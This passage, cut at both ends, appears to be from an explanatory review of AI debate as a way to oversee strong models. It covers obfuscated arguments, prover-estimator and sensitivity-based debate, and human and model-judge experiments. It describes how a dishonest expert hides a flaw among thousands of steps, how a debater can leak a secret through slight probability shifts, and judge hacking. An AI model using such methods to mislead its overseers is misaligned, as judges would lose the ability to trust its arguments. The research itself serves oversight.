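She chooses *X* so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be on either side. Bob has run the test and knows that one of the claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he had factored the number. In the debate about counting primes up to 16, Bob could find Alice's mistake by counting the primes in each half, but here he would need about 1,024 correct guesses in a row.

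Alice can also make the same complaint about Bob's argument that he makes about hers. Bob relies on a proof that the test works, and she can say that the proof contains a mistake she hasn't managed to find.

Barnes and Christiano used this example only as an illustration, because they expected Bob to win. He could persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is far easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her. They saw no such difference between the two sides in physics. An honest argument that a layperson can follow is also long, and one wrong step can ruin it too.

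### A recipe for hiding a flaw

The dishonest expert doesn't need to know where the flaw is. According to Barnes and Christiano, the expert only needs to repeat one move. The expert picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest expert would say, and it should be strong enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The expert then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.

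Their example from formal logic shows why this works. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* a claim with a 50% chance of being true. The expert asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false. If *A* is false, it is the first one, and if *A* is true, it is the second. The expert can then use two more 50% claims, *B* and *C*, to split each assertion again:

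| Truth of *A* | Truth of the other claim | The only false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| *A* is false | *B* is true | If *B*, then *A* |
| *A* is false | *B* is false | If (if *B*, then *A*), then *A* |
| *A* is true | *C* is true | If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*) |
| *A* is true | *C* is false | If (if *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*)), then (if *A*, then *F*) |

Each of the four assertions has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of assertions, but still only one is false, so after 13 rounds there is one false assertion among 8,192.

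### Checking steps at random

If neither expert can point to the flaw, the judge can only check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. An even chance requires checking 5,000 steps, and a judge with time to do that doesn't need a debate.

A large fine doesn't solve this, because honest experts would turn the job down. If an expert earns $100 for an argument in which nobody finds a mistake, and ten checks catch an obfuscated argument once in 1,000 tries, the fine has to be about $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable. But a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000 would, over ten checks, also fine an honest expert about 1% of the time. The honest expert would lose an average of $1,000 in fines on a $100 job.

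Judges in the physics debates would have needed this kind of accuracy. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the experts' largest disagreement over any final step was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest expert, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect.

There is little evidence that people can produce such arguments at will. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with a number of them and looked them over, but had not established the problem firmly enough that it should convince others. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. The history of mathematics offers some support, since mathematicians believed some wrong proofs for years.

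### Experts who are right but can't prove it

A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right to be 90% sure that air resistance won't matter in this one. To prove it to a layperson, the physicist might have to calculate every force from basic principles, in so many steps that an error could go unnoticed. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% sure far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check.

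A payer who accepts long arguments unless someone finds a mistake will therefore pay for obfuscated ones, but rejecting all long arguments will turn away many experts who are right. The honest expert can tell the judge that the opponent's argument looks suspicious, but may be unable to say why. An experienced physicist, for example, may feel from practice that one approach makes a problem messier than another. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice when someone had avoided a simpler argument from energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a normal argument looked like.

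AI models also have knowledge of this kind, because they learn rules of thumb from data and don't keep a record of the evidence. Barnes described a proposal, called imitative generalisation, for checking such knowledge. A model that learns dog breeds from photographs in which every husky stands in snow may learn that snow means husky. Developers would instead search for a written guide to dog breeds that is plausible and fits the photographs. People who know what dogs are, but not the breeds, would rate how plausible each guide sounds and use it to label the photographs. A guide that described huskies by the snow would fit the photographs but sound absurd, so a guide that described their fur and ears would be chosen. Barnes knew of no version that seemed workable. A guide to everything a large model knows would be far too long to read, and it is hard to find a form that people can understand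 and computers can efficiently improve.

### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of the 2020 post suggested that both experts write out their arguments in full beforehand and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough for the experts to write out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned much the same idea into a formal scheme, *doubly-efficient debate*. It is "doubly" efficient because the experts do little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less.

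Alice writes down every step, and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. Alice can't hide a flaw that would take Bob a billion years to find, because he can go through the argument in about the time she took to write it. If people always judge a given step the same way, the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument.

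People don't always agree, though. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state what share of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

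Small errors in such figures can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every share shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that rate.

The number of judgements still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of *K*. When *K* is 1, the published scheme requires about 20 million answers to the single disputed question. That figure may be higher than necessary, because mathematicians often choose generous numbers to keep a proof simple. But the judge has to measure opinion to within 1/600, which takes about 350,000 answers by the ordinary rules of polling.

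The scheme also requires that the experts can predict human judgements very accurately, and that the full argument exists in a form people could check given enough time. For a large computer program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. The physicist who knows from experience that air resistance won't matter has no such argument to write down.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

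In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and she has to show that his estimates are wrong. Three researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version from 2025, and joined the project.

Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. Whatever she gains, he loses. The debate goes as follows:

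1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The more his figure favours her answer, the larger her starting payment.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. He might say, for example, that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
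4. These new figures imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim and the experts split it in the same way, until the judge can decide the last subclaim directly. Alice then gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from the verdict.

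Suppose a claim counts as true if at least two of three experiments support it. The judge can check any one experiment, so a single split is enough. The payments grow from one stage to the next. In this example, the starting payment is at most 0.44, the one for inconsistent figures at most 0.67, and the last at most 1.

| Situation | Bob's figure for the claim | Bob's figure for each experiment | Alice's average pay |
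|---|---|---|---|
| All three support the claim, Alice says it is true, and Bob is honest | 100% | 100% | 0.44 |
| The same, but Bob denies both the claim and its support | 0% | 33% | 0.67 |
| The same, but Bob denies the claim and then admits the support | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Only one supports the claim, Alice says it is true, and neither expert knows which one | 0% | 33% | 0 |

In the second row, Bob says only one experiment supports the claim, which is consistent with his 0%. But the judge checks an experiment that does support it, and Alice earns 1 − 0.33. In the third row, Bob's figures jump from 0% to 100%, and Alice earns the full 0.67 for saying the first figure was too low. Bob therefore loses least by being honest.

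The last row is an obfuscated argument. Bob doesn't know which experiment supports the claim, so he gives each a probability of one third. If Alice picks one and says his probability is too low, she gains 0.67 a third of the time and loses 0.33 the rest of the time, so on average she gains nothing. She would have earned 0.44 by saying that the claim was false. She could profit from the lie if she knew more than Bob about the experiments, but in the proof Bob can ask copies of Alice as many questions as he needs to find out what she knows.

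**Arguments that depend on every step.** Suppose instead that all three experiments have to support the claim, and all three do. Bob can deny the claim and say that exactly one experiment fails, which gives each a 67% chance of supporting it. His figures are consistent, and Alice earns only 0.33 when the judge checks one experiment. She would earn 0.44 if Bob were honest, so he now gains by lying. If the claim depends on 1,000 steps, he can give each a 99.9% chance of holding, and Alice earns 0.001 for a correct argument.

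Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. When all three experiments support the claim, the majority rule has a *ρ* of 1.5, because reversing the conclusion takes two wrong answers. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most 15% of the time. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 1,000.

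An honest expert who has only an unstable argument will fail to convince the judge, even if the argument is correct. The payments can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. But an expert needs only one stable argument, and debate training would reward a model for finding it. For mathematics, where proofs usually depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

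The theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and the argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of splits. In the example this is 1/1.5², or 0.44. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, some Bob can hold her average to about 90% of that amount. This Bob needs to consult Alice a limited number of times, but the number rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split. One factor in the formula is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

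It follows that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in any equilibrium where she chooses her strategy first and Bob responds to it. This result holds on average over many questions, so she may still answer some of them incorrectly. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the correct answers, so developers can't run it on questions that are too hard to answer directly and would have to hope that training finds him.

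### Sampling arguments that can survive a few mistakes

If it takes many mistakes to ruin an argument, the argument is also easier to check at random. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use this to simplify the debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how easily mistakes in those answers could reverse the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and Alice must defend it in the same way. The judge decides the last subclaim.

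For example, Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, and the claim counts as true if a majority do. If it is false, no more than 49 papers really support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking a mistake. If Alice had said that 50 papers supported the claim, Bob could reject her argument without reading any of them, because a single mistake could reverse the result and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time.

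Li and colleagues use the same measure of sensitivity, *ρ*, which is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim. After *d* splits, each debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With three splits and a *ρ* of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, so 191 debates give at least a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. If each of the three splits produces 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 final claims.

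This guarantee improves on the earlier one because it holds for each question separately. Honesty is also the best strategy for each expert whatever the other does, so developers wouldn't need to train Bob to respond to one particular Alice. An honest Alice always wins if she can split the claim into parts she can answer without exceeding the limit on sensitivity.

Li and colleagues also prove that no scheme can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, Bob and the judge together have to examine a number of final claims proportional to *ρ*^*d*. In the example, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 final claims. If every step of a long argument has to be right, they have to check a large share of the steps, however clever the debate rules are. Doing better would require knowing something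 about how people reach their judgements, such as a pattern that links their answers to different questions.

The judge may not need Bob if the argument can survive mistakes in a small share of its steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies schemes with a single expert. According to Li and colleagues, these work when the conclusion can survive a small share of wrong human judgements, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. If at least 100 of 10,000 steps must be wrong to change the conclusion, ten random checks find a mistake about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% when one wrong step is enough.

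### Winning honestly while passing on something else

All these schemes aim at a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that an expert can help the judge reach one and still use the debate for another purpose. In one example, an expert who has to establish that a bridge is unsafe can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

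Their theorems concern the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at each step. She also knows a yes-or-no secret that the judge doesn't need. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the secret is "yes" or subtracts Δ if it is "no". Bob is honest and objects only if her figure differs too much from his own estimate.

Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below a certain limit (1/2,400 when *K* is 1), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation in dispute gives the answer she claims. The information the judge receives about the secret grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. This second result assumes that the true probabilities lie between 1% and 99% and that the secret is genuinely uncertain. When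 Δ is 1/2,400, Δ² times the number of steps reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so the danger is greatest in very long debates.

The result shows that rules that ensure a correct verdict can leave an expert free to influence the judge's other beliefs. It doesn't mean that honest experts lose or that the judge reaches wrong verdicts, and it is unrelated to hidden flaws.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's figures have leaned the same way over many recent steps. If he can look back over 10,000 steps and *K* is 1, he can detect a steady bias of 1/15,000. An Alice who uses this bias wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an unbiased Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60%. The judge must do more work to confirm such an objection, and the remedy covers only this way of leaking a secret.

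### Training models as prover and estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models in a prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, played the prover and the estimator. Larger commercial models decided which subclaims were true.

Guan and Hou ran up to 100 rounds of training. In each round, they held three debates per question and then trained the estimator by the Brier rule, using the larger models' verdicts as the correct answers. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to adapt, as the theory requires.

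Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it hardly behaved differently from the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 rounds.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version shows what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and its next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the whole passage. A verdict on an irrelevant subclaim doesn't show whether the answer is correct, so the rewards were mostly noise.

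Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of small models, though they don't think it refutes prover-estimator debate. They think a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches. Their warning is fair because the theorem concerns only the equilibrium.

However, the experiment is weak evidence that the obstacle is structural. The theorem applies only if the prover can answer its own subclaims, the subclaims settle the claim, and the estimator responds well to the prover's strategy. None of these conditions held, so the results are evidence against this implementation but not against the theorem. The estimator even failed to learn from direct feedback on its probabilities, which is an ordinary training task with no strategy involved. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among the limitations of their work.

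The experiment also didn't test the problem that prover-estimator debate is meant to solve, because none of the arguments contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure the verdicts are reliable, then training the estimator on coherent subclaims before it faces a prover that is also learning. They would test the models on long arguments with hidden mistakes only after those two steps.

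## Experts answering from texts the judge has not read

Guan and Hou advise making sure of the verdicts before training a model on them, but measuring how often a judge is right requires knowing the correct answers. Barnes and colleagues had struggled to find physics questions that suited such a test. A long text creates a gap in knowledge much more easily, because someone who has read a story is an expert on its plot compared with someone who hasn't. The researchers can look up the answer in the story, while the judge has to rely on what the expert says about it.

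### Ought's delegation problem

Ought, the non-profit whose work had prompted the argument about why institutions function, began experiments of this kind in 2019. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of someone who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. Doctors and former patients have useful knowledge, but suppose they care only about the score the questioner gives their answers, which could be money for a person or a training reward for an AI model. Ought wanted to score answers so that these experts would be as helpful as experts who cared about the questioner.

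The questioner can't wait to see which expert was right, because the consequences of surgery may take years to appear and be hard to interpret even then. The questioner also can't follow everything the experts know. If one expert says that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says that the surgery will prove worthwhile within ten years, both answers sound reasonable.

Some related questions are much easier to judge. If two experts list the factors that the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, the questioner can read the posts and reward the better list. *Factored evaluation* means judging a hard answer by way of easier subquestions, split until each can be judged directly. In the surgery example, it works upwards from the posts:

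1. A judge reads the posts, or a recent clinical trial, and picks the better summary of each.
2. With these summaries, a judge picks the better of two lists of factors to consider.
3. Once judges have settled in the same way how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, a judge can choose between "yes" and "no".

Two experts compete at every level, and a different judge handles each question. In a debate, one judge usually reads the whole exchange.

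Ought tried this with a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge hadn't read the article. One expert said that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other said that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, went through the subquestions in a talk. One argument was that the television programme *MythBusters* had shown that a pykrete boat was possible. A new judge had to decide how strong this argument was, which depended on whether the programme's makers had doubted that a full-scale version would work. One expert quoted a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quoted a passage about how the makers had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The last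 judge could pick the second quotation without knowing anything else about the project.

Ought told one expert to be accurate and the other to trick the judge. When the talk's moderator asked whether the honest expert earned a reward, Stuhlmüller said that offering one would be the way to do it in the long run, but that for now Ought relied on people to do the right thing. The experiments therefore test only whether judges can recognise an honest answer, as do the physics debates and most of the later studies.

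### What Ought found

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which each judge had to decide what an album reviewer thought of the music, but could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started the same process again with a new judge. In an extreme case, 22 people worked for over two months on 42 subquestions without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, much as debaters follow one dispute at a time.

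Ought (2020) then tested a simpler version with film reviews. An expert who had read a review made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims, each with its own quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

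| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks separately for each row after seeing the results. Other settings gave accuracies as low as 55% for arguments with subclaims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

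Judges often failed to notice missing evidence. One expert falsely claimed that a film featured high-school activists, quoting a review that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Those phrases fit teenagers, but the reviewer used them to describe immature adults. The opposing expert could reply only with short quotations, and the evidence of the characters' ages was scattered through the review.

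Ought hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps would do better. But if every step has to pass, adding steps gives judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps. A true claim with four steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with 40 steps passes 1.5% of the time.

### Arguments for both answers

Researchers at New York University took up the idea with QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read science fiction stories and argued for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. The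 judges did better when they also saw quotations the writers had selected, but adding the writers' arguments did not help them further.

Each writer had worked without seeing the opposing argument, so nobody had pointed out its flaws. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

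In these experiments, the arguments could add little because the judges could search the story themselves and had the writers' quotations whether or not they saw the arguments. The judges also couldn't ask the writers anything.

### One expert or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) didn't let the judges read the story but let them question the experts. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one expert argues to the judge without an opponent. The consultant defended the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge didn't know which. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge's.

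The participants were 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debating team, who acted as both experts and judges. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as genuine. Consultants had twice as much space. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

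log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm makes this a proper scoring rule, and the small charge for continuing discouraged judges from asking until they had seen most of the story. Experts scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their assigned answer. Judges were on an hourly wage, so their scores affected only their place on a leaderboard.

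| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored log₂(0.5), or −1. Judges averaged better than that only in the debates between people. In the other three settings, judges were right much more often than chance, but their probabilities improved so little per round that the penalty for continuing outweighed the gain.

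The difference between 84% and 74% is only just significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy several months into the study, so the mix of participants differed between the two formats. Still, the mistakes they examined support the result. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote a passage that a debater hides. The most common problem in debates was that the honest expert had overlooked useful evidence, which a better expert would do less often.

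When GPT-4 was the expert, debate had fewer mistakes to correct because the model was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the correct one. It also kept repeating the same quotations.

### More persuasive models

Stronger AI experts produced a clearer difference. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive one. The judges again couldn't see the story. After three rounds, they had a transcript of at most 900 words in which every genuine quotation was marked as verified. In the final phase, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts.

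| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also compared experts of different skill. When both debaters became more persuasive, the one defending the correct answer gained more, and the judge's accuracy rose. When consultants became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy.

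These accuracies also determine how large a prize would make honest work worthwhile. Suppose again that research costs an expert $20, and that an expert who skips it ends up defending a wrong answer. If *a* is the judge's accuracy, a consultant who skips the research lowers the chance of approval by 2*a* − 1, since *a* averages the judge's success with honest and dishonest consultants. For a debater with an honest opponent, skipping the research lowers it by *a* − ½, as in the physics debates. Dividing $20 by these differences gives the smallest prize that would be enough:

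| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people as experts and judges | $42 | $59 |
| Khan and colleagues, people as judges | $36 | $53 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | $250 | $77 |

Consultancy needs a smaller prize than debate when the judge can assess a lone expert fairly well, because an honest debater loses half the time to an equally honest opponent. Debate needs the smaller prize when a lone expert can easily fool the judge, and the results on persuasiveness suggest that this becomes more common as experts improve. The calculation assumes that experts who chose to be dishonest for money would do as well as those the researchers assigned to the wrong answer.

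### Debaters trained to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debating model itself instead of only picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments. They trained Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to win debates about QuALITY stories. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates. It then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side and was trained to write more like the speech that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. This second step didn't require knowing which answers were correct.

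The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It initially agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies to make its confidence more realistic. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

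Arnesen and colleagues also tested *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer but neither consultant sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge reading a case for both answers rather than from the experts' replies to each other. However, judges in double consultancy did not become more accurate as the consultants became more skilled.

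### Questions with no hidden text

Debate has most clearly outperformed an unaided judge when the experts argued about stories the judge couldn't read and software verified their quotations. Each verified quotation gave the judge a small piece of ground truth. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest expert could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The iceberg problem has no equivalent of these quotations. The judge can see the whole problem but can't reason about it reliably, and neither expert can quote a passage that would settle it.

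Quotations can't fully explain debate's success. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debaters. Evidently it helped that an opponent could respond to misleadingly chosen quotations. But hiding the text still makes debate look good compared with no help, since a judge who knows nothing about a story can only guess. Physics questions would be a fairer test. The judge would be worse at physics than the experts but would see everything they see, and debate would have to beat the judge's own attempt at the answer.

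Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose at random which answer the consultant argued for. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when there was a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there wasn't.

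Random assignment also makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right half the time if that answer was assigned at random, but 90% of the time if the consultant chose it and chooses correctly 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the experts choose which answer to defend, and judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

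Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to the physics test in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took multiple-choice questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, a larger set covering 285 graduate-level disciplines, and kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were both weaker than the experts.

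| What helped the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Experts trying to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate more than doubled the judges' accuracy, but this is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who knows the experts' two answers, one of which is right, would get 50% by tossing a coin. Always siding with the expert that was right more often would have given 64.6%, more than any format achieved.

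The results also depended on the judge. On the GPQA questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 64% of the time after debates between one pair of experts and 69% after debates between the other. Gemma was right 50% and 47% of the time, even though it had done no worse than GPT-4o-mini when each model answered the same questions alone. Judging an argument seems to take an ability that answering questions alone doesn't measure.

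In the most successful format, each expert could adopt the other's answer. The experts ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer, so the judge contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions to look for the truth, and warn that the experts may agree on a wrong answer. If the experts' pay depended on the judge's approval, they could both settle on whichever answer sounded better, and neither would argue against it.

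### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to predict when debate will help a judge who can see the whole question. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it thought the solution was right and why. A weaker model, the judge, read both sides and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test.

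Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure instead of accuracy, because accuracy can reward a judge who accepts everything. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 60% accurate without detecting any mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score is high only if the judge gives that verdict in most of the cases that deserve it and in few others. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of about 0.38.

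Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of expert and judge, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no significant difference. Two conditions separated these groups:

1. The critic's macro-F1 in classifying solutions was higher than that of the judge who saw only the problem and the solution.
2. The judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

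The threshold for the critic is therefore relative to the judge. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was at best 0.7 points better than the judge. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, so that alone isn't enough. One judge in the unsuccessful pairings was gpt-oss-20B. When its verdict was correct, it had checked the solution for itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters, and Elasky and colleagues consider five pairings too few to establish a rule.

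Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) rewrote their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* in June, adding mathematics problems and reporting gains in five of eight cases. A commenter pointed out that macro-F1 might favour debate, because judges in consultancy tend to say "correct" more often. The researchers replied with the differences in accuracy, which were significant in the same five cases, at about 11 points for the puzzles, 8 for programming, and 5 and 2.5 for mathematics.

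One of the mathematics gains disappears when debate is compared with reading the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.75 after a debate and 0.68 after hearing the proposer defend its solution, but it also scored 0.75 when it read the solution with no defence. In that case, debate only made up for the harm done by one-sided advocacy. In the successful pairings for programming and the puzzles, debate also beat reading the solution alone. The critic's opening statement accounted for all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

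The judges in these 2026 experiments were all AI models, which may do worse than people. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were 12 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo after debates, although neither could read the texts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites the 2023 and 2024 studies by Michael, Khan and Kenton and their colleagues in its summary of how human and model judges do in debate and consultancy.

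Elasky and colleagues' critic was also free to agree with the proposer and had no reason to mislead the judge. The same commenter objected that this was an aid to grading, not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed it wasn't adversarial. In their results for one pair of models that had benefited from debate, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably due to harder problems, but the researchers think judges were often just following the critic. A judge who does that is only as reliable as the critic, so a critic who earned more from a wrong verdict could often get one.

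## AI models trained to win over a weaker judge

In most experiments so far, the experts argued as the researchers told them to. When developers train a model, the judge's verdict is the model's reward, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of improving its answers, which is called *judge hacking*.

### Human judges and persuasive errors

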